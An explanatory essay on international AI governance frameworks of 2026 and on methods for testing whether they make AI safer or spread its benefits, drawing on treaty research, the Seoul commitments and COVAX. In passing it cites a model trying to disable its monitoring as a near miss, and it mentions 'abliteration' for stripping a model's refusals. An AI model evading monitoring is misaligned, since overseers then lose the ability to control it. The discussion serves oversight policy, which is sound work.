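# International AI frameworks: how to tell whether they serve all countries, and why countries join or stay out

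## What international AI frameworks offer, and the dispute over whom they serve

International AI frameworks are arrangements through which governments cooperate on artificial intelligence. They range from a page of principles signed by a few leaders to a treaty organisation with its own headquarters. Governments have set up most of the current ones since 2024. The United States, China, several European governments and the United Nations all sponsor at least one. The sponsors promise, in similar terms, that AI will be safer or more secure and that more countries will share in its benefits.

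A government invited to join an international AI framework has to judge whether joining will make the country safer or better off, or will mainly help whoever proposed it. Some of the loudest answers come from the sponsors' rivals. When the United States and nine partners signed a declaration in November 2026 on protecting the supply chains behind advanced AI, a commentary in a Chinese official newspaper, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), accused them of building "an exclusive small circle" in the name of security. Six months earlier, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) had made the opposite charge, against Chinese diplomacy, in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*. Both charges concern motives, but a government deciding whether to sign also needs to know about results.

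### The frameworks of late 2026, by what they do

It helps to sort the frameworks by what they do before asking who is behind them, because a discussion forum and a chip alliance fail in different ways.

The main discussion forum is the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was created by the General Assembly and first met in Geneva in July 2026. Every member state has an equal seat. According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN's agency for digital technologies, the Dialogue's purpose is AI governance that reflects the priorities of all nations, including those without advanced AI sectors. Governments compare practices there and look for common approaches, but they don't make binding rules.

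The UN also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to provide scientific advice. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and give governments a shared body of evidence to argue from. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies in its first report. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

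Two political declarations date from the autumn of 2026. The leaders of Norway and Finland head the list of signatories to the first, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The signatories ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and ask UN members to explore a new international institution that could set and verify standards (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Seven weeks later, nine governments, including France, and nine AI companies signed the Paris Declaration. It is more specific about methods, and its signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to share warnings of serious incidents (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

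The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government AI testing institutes. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members include institutes in the United States, the European Union, Japan, Kenya and Britain. According to the British AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members compare tools for testing AI systems, and in July 2026 they completed their first joint guidance on good testing practice.

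China sponsors the one treaty organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its founding members signed the agreement in July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes WAICO's aim as AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair" and reports that President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South.

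Pax Silica is only loosely the American counterpart, since it deals with supply chains. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the semiconductors, critical minerals, energy and infrastructure on which advanced AI depends. This group issued the November declaration that the Chinese newspaper objected to. The declaration never names China, as Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out, but it discusses economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfers at length.

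The last group is two-country channels, and the one between Washington and Beijing matters most. In September, Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two governments would open a line of communication for AI-related incidents. In November, President Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

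These categories overlap. The Paris signatories want to use the testing network for their evaluation work, and Pax Silica both issues declarations and pays for projects. Legal form is also a poor guide to how much a framework requires of its members. At a closed discussion among policy specialists in July 2026, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, speakers described WAICO as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments, even though it has a treaty.

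### Benefits for everyone and benefits for members

Economists call street lighting a public good because it lights the pavement even for households that refused to pay for it. A fenced swimming pool is a club good, since many people can use it but the club can turn non-members away. Public goods invite free riding, which means enjoying a benefit while leaving others to provide it.

A lower risk of AI catastrophe is a public good in this sense. Suppose testers find that a new model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, so its developer delays the release. The delay costs that developer money, but it protects people everywhere, including in countries that never joined a framework, and nobody could limit the protection to members. The Paris Declaration similarly describes the opportunities and risks of frontier models as "inherently global".

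The burden falls on far fewer countries. According to the UN panel's report, as relayed by Tanner and colleagues, the United States accounts for roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China for roughly 15%. Any rule that slows frontier development would therefore mostly affect these two countries, since most others have no frontier developer.

So a signature can mean very different things from one country to the next. A framework's depth is how far it requires its members to act differently from how they would have acted anyway, and the same rule can be deeper for some members than for others. A demand for safety tests before release, for example, requires much more of countries with frontier AI developers. The president of Kenya and the prime minister of Iceland both signed the Call for Control, but neither country has a frontier developer that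 would have to change anything. Their signatures may still be useful because they put pressure on the countries that do. But a framework can collect many such signatures without the laboratories changing what they do.

Access to AI is mostly a club good, because somebody controls the gate. Chips are the clearest case. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, has the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, explaining that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, is still the best one that China can buy under licence. That same week the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese customers who rent computing power in data centres abroad, so the gate can close even on people who never take delivery of a chip. (A strict economist would call a single chip a private good, since two data centres can't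 both install it. What a framework can offer its members is access to the supply.)

Access to AI models can also be restricted. Tanner and colleagues report that after the US government held up the release of Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models. Training is even easier to restrict, because a school can choose whom it admits. Pax Silica's projects include a "Foundry School" with Stanford University, which IANS's *AI security* (2026) describes as a way to develop a curriculum in advanced manufacturing.

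The line between the two kinds of good isn't always clear. An open-weight model, one whose files anybody can download, is much closer to the street lamp than to the pool. Someone at the July discussion suggested that China had built up other countries' abilities more through such releases than through diplomatic commitments. Members can also keep some results of safety work to themselves. The Paris signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations, so a smaller group keeps the sensitive ones, presumably those that would help an attacker.

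A government benefits from lower AI risk whether or not it joins a framework, so that benefit alone gives it little selfish reason to sign up and pay. Access to chips or training does give it a reason. The consultations before the Global Dialogue offer some support for this. ITU reports that, in more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning the skills and institutions that a country needs to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. This is weak evidence, though, because a ranking in a UN consultation doesn't commit anyone to anything.

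Countries can disagree over a framework that benefits them all, because each may care about its relative gain as well as its total gain. A country's relative gain is what it gains compared with its rivals. For example, a city might want to put a bus stop outside one of two rival cafés. Both would get more customers, but the owner further from the stop might oppose the plan because the other café would gain more and could use the money to drive its neighbour out of business.

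Dealings between the United States and China show where this worry applies. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and that this had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he argued that American laboratories must keep their lead, and he defended the limits on chips. These positions are consistent because avoiding an accidental war gives neither country an advantage, whereas a shipment of advanced chips would help China close the gap.

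### Two claims about who joins

Uptake means how many countries, and which ones, join a framework and then meet its requirements. The argument over self-interest rests on two claims about uptake. The first is that uptake will be broad if a framework actually makes AI safer or speeds up development. The second is that uptake will stay limited if a framework looks self-serving.

Both claims sound like common sense, but either could be wrong. Free riding is the obvious problem with the claim about benefits. A framework that lowered the risk of global catastrophe might have very few members, because other countries would benefit without joining. Many countries might sign one that couldn't be enforced, because they would give up nothing by doing so.

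A sponsor that controls chips, models or money can attract countries to a framework that looks self-serving by reserving access for members, a benefit known as a club good. This weakens the claim that self-serving frameworks put countries off. Pax Silica is fairly open about its American purpose, and the grant programme behind its cargo-tracking project in Panama is listed under the heading "Economic Statecraft". It still had 24 signatories by June 2026. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica that month, signed the WAICO agreement in July and, through its president, endorsed the Call for Control in September. The charges against Washington and Beijing did not keep it out of either camp.

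How fair a framework looks also matters, because countries might stay out of a fair one that was launched clumsily or join a lopsided one that was described warmly. Sponsors seem to know this. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, told IANS that it was meant to be "a two-way street", and WAICO's founding agreement refers to benefits for all humanity.

A framework can also serve its sponsor and everyone else at once. Every sponsor here has something to gain. China gets an international organisation in Shanghai. The United States gets supply chains that rivals would find harder to disrupt. European governments that signed the Paris Declaration get promises of disclosure from American companies whose models their citizens use. The UN has an interest too. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, said at the opening of the Global Dialogue that part of the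 point was to show that the organisation is "not lost in the past or too slow to act".

The sponsor's gains don't by themselves count against a framework, and a sponsor that benefits may be more likely to keep funding it. The complaint that a framework is self-serving is fair if the sponsor gains by making members worse off, or if members end up no better off than they would have been without the framework. For Panama, this depends on what its ports would have installed otherwise and who will be able to see the shipping data once the American system is running.

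## Testing whether a framework makes AI safer

A framework makes AI safer if people suffer fewer or smaller harms than they would have suffered without it. Nobody can observe the world without the framework, so an assessor has to estimate what would have happened there. The estimate is much easier to defend if the assessor wrote down beforehand what to look for. The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the harm. "Unsafe AI" is too vague, but "criminals using frontier models to break into hospital networks" is specific enough to look for.
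2. Trace the steps from the text to the harm. Suppose governments agree that outside experts must test every frontier model before release. Developers then have to let the testers in, the testers have to find weaknesses, and the developers have to fix them or hold the model back. Only then do criminals get less help and hospitals suffer fewer break-ins.
3. Choose an indicator for each step. In this example they could be the share of new models that outsiders tested, the number of serious weaknesses they found, the number of releases that developers changed as a result, the time a skilled team needs to get past the released model's safeguards, and the number and cost of break-ins.
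4. Record every indicator before the framework starts. If outsiders were already testing eight models in ten, a later figure of eight in ten is no achievement.
5. Say in advance what would count as failure. An assessor might decide that the framework has failed if, after two years, no developer has changed a release because of a test.

Meetings and published documents are the easiest things to count, but they come at the start of this chain. The outcomes at the end matter most and are the hardest to interpret. Break-ins to hospital computer systems could double in a year when models became much better at hacking, even if the tests had prevented many more. The indicators in the middle are easier to interpret. If a skilled team needed two hours to get past a typical model's safeguards before the framework and needs two hundred hours afterwards, the safeguards have improved, even if the number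 of attacks has gone up.

That still leaves open whether the framework caused the improvement.

### Members that would have behaved well anyway

The countries that join a treaty are often the ones that would have obeyed its rules anyway, so better behaviour among members doesn't prove that the treaty caused it. Researchers call this problem selection.

Governments often write treaties that require hardly more than they already planned to do, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that the treaty required little change. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this argument in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They largely accepted other scholars' finding that governments mostly follow international rules even with little enforcement, but rejected the conclusion that enforcement matters little.

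Political scientists later debated this question using a rule of the International Monetary Fund. A government that accepts Article VIII of the Fund's charter promises not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Beth Simmons found that governments that had accepted the article were less likely to impose such restrictions, and concluded that the promise restrained them. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that the promise might only screen governments, by attracting those that already meant to keep payments open. When she used a statistical model that allowed for unrecorded reasons for signing, little of the apparent effect remained. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared signatories with non-signatories that had looked similar beforehand, and found that the promise still made a difference. They also pointed out that a treaty can both screen and constrain.

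These researchers disagreed even though they had decades of records on many countries. Someone assessing an AI framework has at most a few years of records, on perhaps a dozen companies that matter.

The wording of the Paris Declaration gives a particular reason to worry about selection. In the text on the Dutch government's website, frontier developers promise to support independent evaluation of their models "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets outsiders test its models could probably keep that promise without changing what it does.

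### Catastrophes are too rare to count

Counting the worst harms doesn't help much either, because they are so rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that a framework would cut the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1% if it worked. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 90.4% (0.99^10) if the framework worked and 81.7% (0.98^10) if it didn't. Someone who started out thinking it equally likely that the framework worked or did nothing should, after ten years without a catastrophe, be only 52.5% confident that it worked (90.4 / (90.4 + 81.7)).

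So assessors need evidence that builds up faster, such as near misses. These might include a model that tried to disable its monitoring and failed, or a hole in the safeguards that a researcher found before any criminal did. Such events are common enough to count, but a good framework encourages people to report them, so the number of reports may rise while the danger falls. To check for this, assessors can look at incidents that came to light some other way, through journalists or independent researchers, and work out what share the developer had already reported. If that share goes up, reporting has improved, and the trend in near misses becomes easier to trust.

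Changed release decisions are even better evidence, because they affect harm more directly. The developer and the tester would each record the planned release date, what the test found and what the developer did about it. The assessor then has to ask whether anyone would have acted without the framework. No international framework required the US government to hold up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, so a framework shouldn't get credit for a delay like that one.

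Researchers usually correct for selection by comparing members with non-members that looked similar before the framework began. But this comparison can make a framework look weaker than it is if the framework also influences non-members. For example, Google did not sign the Paris Declaration. If it started publishing its test results in the Paris format because its customers had come to expect that, members and non-members would look alike, even though the declaration had changed both.

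Researchers can also compare countries that join at different times. If outside testing became more common in one country just after it joined in 2027, and in another just after it joined in 2029, a general industry trend would not explain that pattern well. But governments choose when to join, and one that was already about to tighten its rules might sign then because joining would require few further changes.

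A simpler method is to ask the people involved. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* examines a World Health Organization code on recruiting health workers from abroad. Researchers interviewed informed people in four high-income countries eleven months after governments adopted the code, and again after four years. Both times, most said the code had led to no significant change in policy or regulation in their countries. Interviews depend on memory and honesty, but the researchers asked directly what difference the code had made, and the second round made it less likely that the code was just slow to take effect.

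### How older treaties have done

AI frameworks are too young to have produced much evidence of this kind, so it helps to look at the record of older treaties. Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first systematic review of that record in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. Hoffman wrote in a summary for Democracy Without Borders, a campaign group, that the review took ten years. The team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects in numbers. Poirier said in an interview with Nautilus, *Do International Treaties Work?*, that only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail to combine their results, and that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

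The team's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists comparisons by policy field and by enforcement among the planned analyses. This is reassuring because researchers who choose comparisons after seeing the data can usually find an apparent pattern.

The original studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, so the team put the results on one scale by converting each into a z-statistic, which measures how far an effect is from zero relative to its uncertainty. A z-statistic doesn't measure how large the benefit was, since a small effect measured precisely can have a higher z-statistic than a large one measured roughly.

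Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. They found no measurable effect in the other five fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful associations, with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman think that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

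Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, where a court, committee or other authority can impose a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion. Mechanisms for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This counts against the Paris Declaration, which relies heavily on disclosure and reporting.

These results are uncertain and may not carry over to AI. Poirier and Hoffman accept that some treaties may look ineffective only because nobody has studied them rigorously enough. The finding on enforcement may also reflect selection bias, since governments might accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to keep. Transparency may work differently in a technical field, because a rival laboratory can sometimes rerun a published safety test within days, while a government can dispute a report about its prisons for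 years.

The review is also somewhat encouraging about small declarations. Treaties negotiated by smaller groups tended to have larger effects, and Poirier mentioned groups of fewer than about five countries. Treaties negotiated through the World Trade Organization or the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had measurable effects, while those negotiated through UN agencies did not. The WTO and the OECD deal largely with economic matters, so this may partly reflect the trade result. The studies also found larger effects at signing than at later stages, when a treaty passes into law. Poirier suggests that this is because negotiations bring press attention and contact between governments, which may have more effect than the legal obligation does years later. An assessor should therefore measure a framework's effects soon after signing and again once the attention has faded.

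### What became of the Seoul promises

The closest thing to a track record for frontier AI comes from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, here meaning a company policy, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would define the levels of risk it considered intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below those levels.

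Most signatories kept the promise to publish. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies, three-fifths of the signatories. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the commitments led to nine policies at most, and some of those nine companies might have followed the first three without any summit.

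Shared limits on risk did much worse. According to TVC News, governments and companies had agreed that the 2025 Paris summit would define red lines, levels of risk that would require an international response. The summit did not define them. Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity", and Britain refused to sign its declaration, partly because it thought the text offered too little practical clarity about global governance.

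In 2026 Anthropic dropped its own promise never to train or deploy a model before showing that its safety measures were good enough. *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand*, a newsletter from the French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), describes this as the company's flagship commitment. It is hard to say whether dropping it also broke the Seoul commitments, because each company had set its own limits and could revise them. An assessor who only counted published policies would have missed the change. The useful indicator would have been how often a company held a model back because it had reached a limit the company set beforehand.

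### Turning the Paris Declaration into checks

An assessor can start earlier with the Paris Declaration of November 2026. The French presidency announced in Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) that states, developers and researchers had committed to concrete actions. It published the declaration under a different title, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories cited "the urgency of achieving tangible and immediate results", but they set no deadlines.

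An assessor therefore has to supply the dates. The dates in the table below are counted from the signing on 9 November 2026. These dates and the pass marks are suggestions, and a stricter assessor could choose others, as long as they do so before the results arrive.

| What the signatories promised | Check | Date | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluating frontier models | Two institutes test the same five models separately, using the common method | 9 November 2027 | They give at least four of the five models the same risk rating |
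| Published findings in a shared repository | Compare the repository with a list of the signatories' frontier releases | Repository open by 9 May 2027; contents checked on 9 November 2027 | At least nine releases in ten have an entry in the standard format within 60 days |
| Mechanisms for shutting models down | An outside observer watches an unannounced drill on a model in training and on one in internal use | 9 November 2027 | Every signatory that develops frontier models stops both within a time it named beforehand |
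| Alerts about serious incidents | Send a mock alert, then compare a year of real alerts with the incidents that became public | Mock alert by 9 February 2027; comparison on 9 November 2027 | The mock alert reaches every signatory government within 24 hours, and developers had reported three-quarters of the incidents |

The common evaluation framework is meant to cover misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control over a model. If two institutes got the same results, that would show that the method is reliable, but their results could match even if the test had nothing to do with real danger. The assessor should also record whether any developer changed a release because of a test result.

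The promise to publish covers only "non-sensitive" findings, so a company could withhold an embarrassing finding by calling it sensitive. Signatories could address this by publishing how many findings they withheld and a broad reason for each, without revealing the content. Otherwise, readers won't know whether an entry is short because the model is safe or because the company withheld findings out of caution.

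The promise about shutdown has the firmest wording of the four. Developers "commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms", and the promise applies during training and internal use as well as after release. Any company can presumably turn off its own servers, so the drill has to test whether somebody has the authority to do it quickly, even at a bad moment when customers are waiting. The promise covers only operations within the developer's control, and a company cannot shut down other people's copies of a model once it has released the files. The signatories acknowledge a related danger, "abliteration", which means altering a model's internals so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but they promised no particular remedy.

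The commitment on alerts sounds strong in its opening sentence and becomes weaker in the details. The signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They could fail the mock alert without breaking their word. This is a good reason to keep two questions apart: whether the signatories did what they promised, and whether anyone is safer. (The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to open could face the same mock alert.)

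CeSIA criticises the declaration as a whole for being unenforceable. Stanciuc (2026), who reported the criticism in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, added that the signatories had agreed no shared limits on risk. Without such limits, two companies could get the same alarming result from the same test, and one could cancel its release while the other went ahead. The common evaluation framework would give no basis for deciding which company had acted wrongly.

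CeSIA's complaint is about what happens to a signatory that breaks a commitment. President Macron said everyone at the meeting had made commitments on independent and public evaluation, alerts after serious incidents, and responsibility for developers, but that doesn't address the complaint. The declaration's second commitment addresses it better. The signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, under the oversight of those authorities. The authorities could therefore enforce those standards where national law includes penalties. But a company faces those penalties whether or not it signed in Paris, so the declaration adds something only if it leads governments to write stricter standards or to enforce the ones they have.

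CeSIA therefore seems right about the current text. Defenders of the declaration can still hope that it will work through the attention around its signing, as some treaties in Hoffman's review may have. The table would provide a way to test this within a year.

### What the testing network has produced

The Paris signatories want the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science to make testing methods and results easier to compare across regions. Institutes in the network ran their first joint test in November 2024, checking Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B for general knowledge, made-up answers and ability in several languages. By July 2025 the members had also tested AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions, for data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity risks. The joint guidance of July 2026 followed.

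*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination, where governments announce common goals and pursue them separately, from collaboration, where they do the work together. It classes a ministerial statement from the Seoul summit, signed by 27 countries and the European Union, as coordination, and a joint testing exercise by the American and British institutes as collaboration.

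Still, the exercises were mostly about how to test, and better testing makes AI safer only if somebody acts on the results. For the network, the strongest indicator would be how often a government or developer changed a decision because of a result that another country's institute had shared. A weaker one would be whether two institutes now disagree less about the same model than they did in 2024.

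### When safety work helps an attacker or a rival

Sharing test results and methods can also do harm, which an assessor has to subtract from the benefits. Bucknall and colleagues discuss several such harms. Safety research may make models more capable everywhere. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, was safety work that also improved performance. Cooperation may help a rival catch up, through the results themselves or through access to people and equipment. It may also expose secrets, especially when governments test whether a model can explain how to make weapons. And a partner acting in bad faith could put a backdoor in software that both sides use.

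A government that leads in AI will worry most about helping a rival catch up. A government without frontier companies has less to lose from that, and its main concern is probably that dangerous knowledge will reach criminals or terrorists.

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes that before sharing anything, an institute check whether it contains a company's private information and whether a leak would advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. Thurnherr would share testing standards, definitions of an incident and testing software with the whole network by default, but decide case by case on detailed testing methods. Testers often have to find ways to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, and instructions for doing so would be useful to an attacker. Thurnherr would keep test results from unreleased models and detailed reports of cyberattacks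 on frontier companies out of the network for now, though an institute might share some of this material with a close ally.

Two of the Paris commitments conflict with this scheme. The signatories suggest that their public repository could hold "red-teaming protocols", which are instructions for attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Thurnherr would hesitate to give detailed versions of these even to other governments' institutes. The signatories also want governments and companies to share timely information about serious cyber incidents with each other, but Thurnherr fears that detailed reports would reveal a frontier company's vulnerabilities and make its models easier to steal.

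Sharing less detail would solve part of the problem. A government can warn other governments that thieves have stolen a model, and roughly what the model can do, without explaining how they got in. But an assessor needs detail to judge whether the tests were any good, so some of the evidence that a framework works will have to be restricted to a few people. The declaration's signatories could let a few independent reviewers see the restricted findings and publish only the reviewers' verdict.

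Rivals can cooperate more safely on some subjects than on others. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that shared protocols and research on verification (ways to check that the other side is keeping an agreement) may suit them particularly well. They recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. The United States wanted Soviet weapons to have such locks, and the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about its own weapons.

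## Testing whether a framework speeds up beneficial uses of AI

Sponsors also promise that AI will do more good for more people, sooner. Measuring results is a better way to check this than counting AI projects, because a project can run for years without helping anyone. The results to look for are more patients surviving or recovering, pupils learning more, bigger harvests or smaller losses, scientific discoveries that others can confirm and use, and public services that issue permits and pensions faster and with fewer mistakes.

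Evidence about such results comes at four levels. Suppose a framework offers clinics software that looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays:

1. Resources promised: the sponsor announces that 200 clinics will get the software.
2. Resources delivered: 150 clinics have it installed and working.
3. Use: a year later, staff in 90 clinics run it on most of their X-rays.
4. Measured improvement: patients in those 90 clinics start treatment earlier, and fewer of them die, than in similar clinics that are still waiting for the software.

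Most of what a government hears about a new framework will be promises, because improvements can take years to measure.

The comparison with waiting clinics matters because useful technology often spreads without help. If the clinics would have bought similar software two years later anyway, the framework deserves credit only for two years of earlier diagnoses, though that can still be a large benefit. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for generations. For a century, mothers and babies died without access to the device. A Flemish surgeon demonstrated a similar one in 1723, and within a decade forceps were becoming part of ordinary medical practice.

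Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, two philosophers at Google DeepMind, argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They give five arguments: some people need technology to secure their human rights; sharing it can do great good with little sacrifice; nobody chooses where to be born; inventors build on knowledge and work from all over the world; and the rules of the world economy are unjust. The arguments have gaps, and they admit several. For example, the argument from human rights weakens once people's basic needs are met, and the one about contributions doesn't clearly cover small children, who haven't contributed yet. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on the five arguments together. They accept that inventors may deserve more than other people, but deny that inventors may keep all the benefit.

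The paper doesn't settle how much anyone is owed or how they should get it, so it gives assessors no threshold for judging a framework. Its definition of a material benefit is more useful, because it requires that the person actually be in a position to enjoy the benefit. This rules out a "theoretical opportunity" that depends on something the person lacks. A free chatbot, for example, doesn't count as a benefit to a farmer without an internet connection. By this standard, a framework that can only show what it promised and delivered hasn't yet shown that it benefits anyone.

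### What happened to COVAX's two billion doses

COVAX, the international scheme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines, shows that a scheme can deliver far less than it promises. The World Health Organization, UNICEF, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the epidemic-preparedness coalition CEPI ran it from 2020, and 190 economies had signed up by the end of that year. The scheme aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. In September 2021, *COVAX*, an article on Gavi's website (Joi, 2021), put the forecast at 1.4 billion, a quarter less than in June. The scheme delivered 957 million, according to *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* (Pushkaran, Chattu and Narayanan, 2024), or 48% of the target.

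The main reason was that rich countries bought first. Between October 2020 and May 2021, the European Union bought about two billion doses, roughly COVAX's whole target, while COVAX bought almost none. Many of the rich countries that bought early were COVAX members. Money also came late. A Gavi spokesperson told Health Policy Watch, a news site, that donors did not fully finance the fund for poorer countries until June 2021, by which time governments' own deals had tied up most of that year's doses.

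Then India halted its vaccine exports. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025) found that before 2022 COVAX depended heavily on a single source of supply, and the Serum Institute of India was one of its key suppliers. Joi adds that some factories were slow to increase production and that regulators had yet to approve several vaccines. Some critics also blame patents, which let manufacturers limit supply. According to *Shared health governance, mutual collective accountability, and transparency in COVAX*, COVAX stayed out of the campaign to waive them, saying that such negotiations were not its business.

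The headline figure slightly understates how well COVAX did. An independent evaluation published by Gavi found that 833 million of the doses went to the poorer countries that the donor fund supported, against a target of 950 million for those countries. But deliveries to them were small and sporadic for the first six months of 2021 and picked up strongly only in the last three. The total for the year doesn't show this delay, which mattered a great deal in a pandemic.

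Vaccines also protect no one until they are administered. In June 2021 Gavi approved $775 million to help countries administer doses, but little of it was available to them by the end of the year. In Nigeria, 58% of immunisation centres had no electricity, according to Pushkaran and colleagues, which is a serious problem for a vaccine that needs a freezer.

When COVAX closed in December 2023, it had delivered nearly two billion doses, two years late. Gavi (2023) reported that 57% of people in the 92 poorer economies had received two doses, compared with 67% worldwide, and that the scheme had helped avert at least 2.7 million deaths in those economies. The estimate of deaths comes from modelling by Imperial College London, so it depends on what the modellers assumed would have happened without COVAX's doses. Even if the true figure is half as large, COVAX did a great deal of good. But it also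 broke its main promise, which would have left a health minister who had planned around it in 2020 badly unprepared.

The closest parallel to vaccines in AI is computing power. Chips can also run short, and a framework that promised them to poorer members would be competing for them with companies from its richest members. An assessor should ask who gets served first in a shortage and whether the framework already has the money to keep its promise. The parallel doesn't hold for models that anyone can download.

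### How unequal access is now

The largest AI supercomputers are mostly in the United States and China. Most people don't need one to benefit from AI, but they do need an internet connection, which about two billion people lack, according to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh. About 90% of people in Europe and the Americas use the internet, compared with 37% in sub-Saharan Africa in 2023, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI. One study in sub-Saharan Africa found that 47% of people in cities had access, compared with 12% in rural areas, and another found that women were 37% less likely than men to use mobile internet. A country's average rate of internet use can therefore be high even if few of its farmers can use a new AI service meant for them.

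Price is another barrier, though it can improve much faster than cables and power lines can. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or at least a fifth of the average income in the poorest group of countries. A developer making moderate use of a leading model paid about $18 a month, which was 17% of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia. These figures are probably out of date already, because the cost of using a model of a given quality has been falling fast and free versions are available in most countries.

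### What governments can share

Dennis and colleagues define benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's benefits, and sort the options into three forms.

| What is shared | Examples | Attraction | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The means to build AI | Computing power, training for engineers, data, knowledge of training methods | Countries can build systems for their own languages and needs, and rely less on foreign companies | Expensive; one resource is worth little without the others; may help people build dangerous systems |
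| Access to finished systems | Subsidised use, lower prices in poorer countries, open-weight models | Recipients avoid the cost of development, and providers gain users | Possible misuse; useless without power and internet; recipients may become dependent |
| Money earned from AI | A share of company profits, larger aid budgets, a global fund | Recipients can spend it on whatever they need most | Shareholders and voters may resist; hard to decide who should receive it and through whom |

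People who favour benefit sharing have different reasons. Some want poorer countries to grow faster, and others want those countries to control their own technology. Governments of countries with leading AI companies may hope to win allies and customers, or to persuade other countries to accept safety rules. These aims can conflict. If a health ministry comes to depend on one foreign company's model, a campaigner for technological independence would call that a failure, but the company's home government might welcome it.

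Benefit sharing may be redundant, which is the most awkward objection for a framework's sponsors. By early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times in total, without a treaty to arrange it. A framework deserves little credit for benefits the market already provides. The case for one is stronger where the market is slow, as with tools for a language that few paying customers speak.

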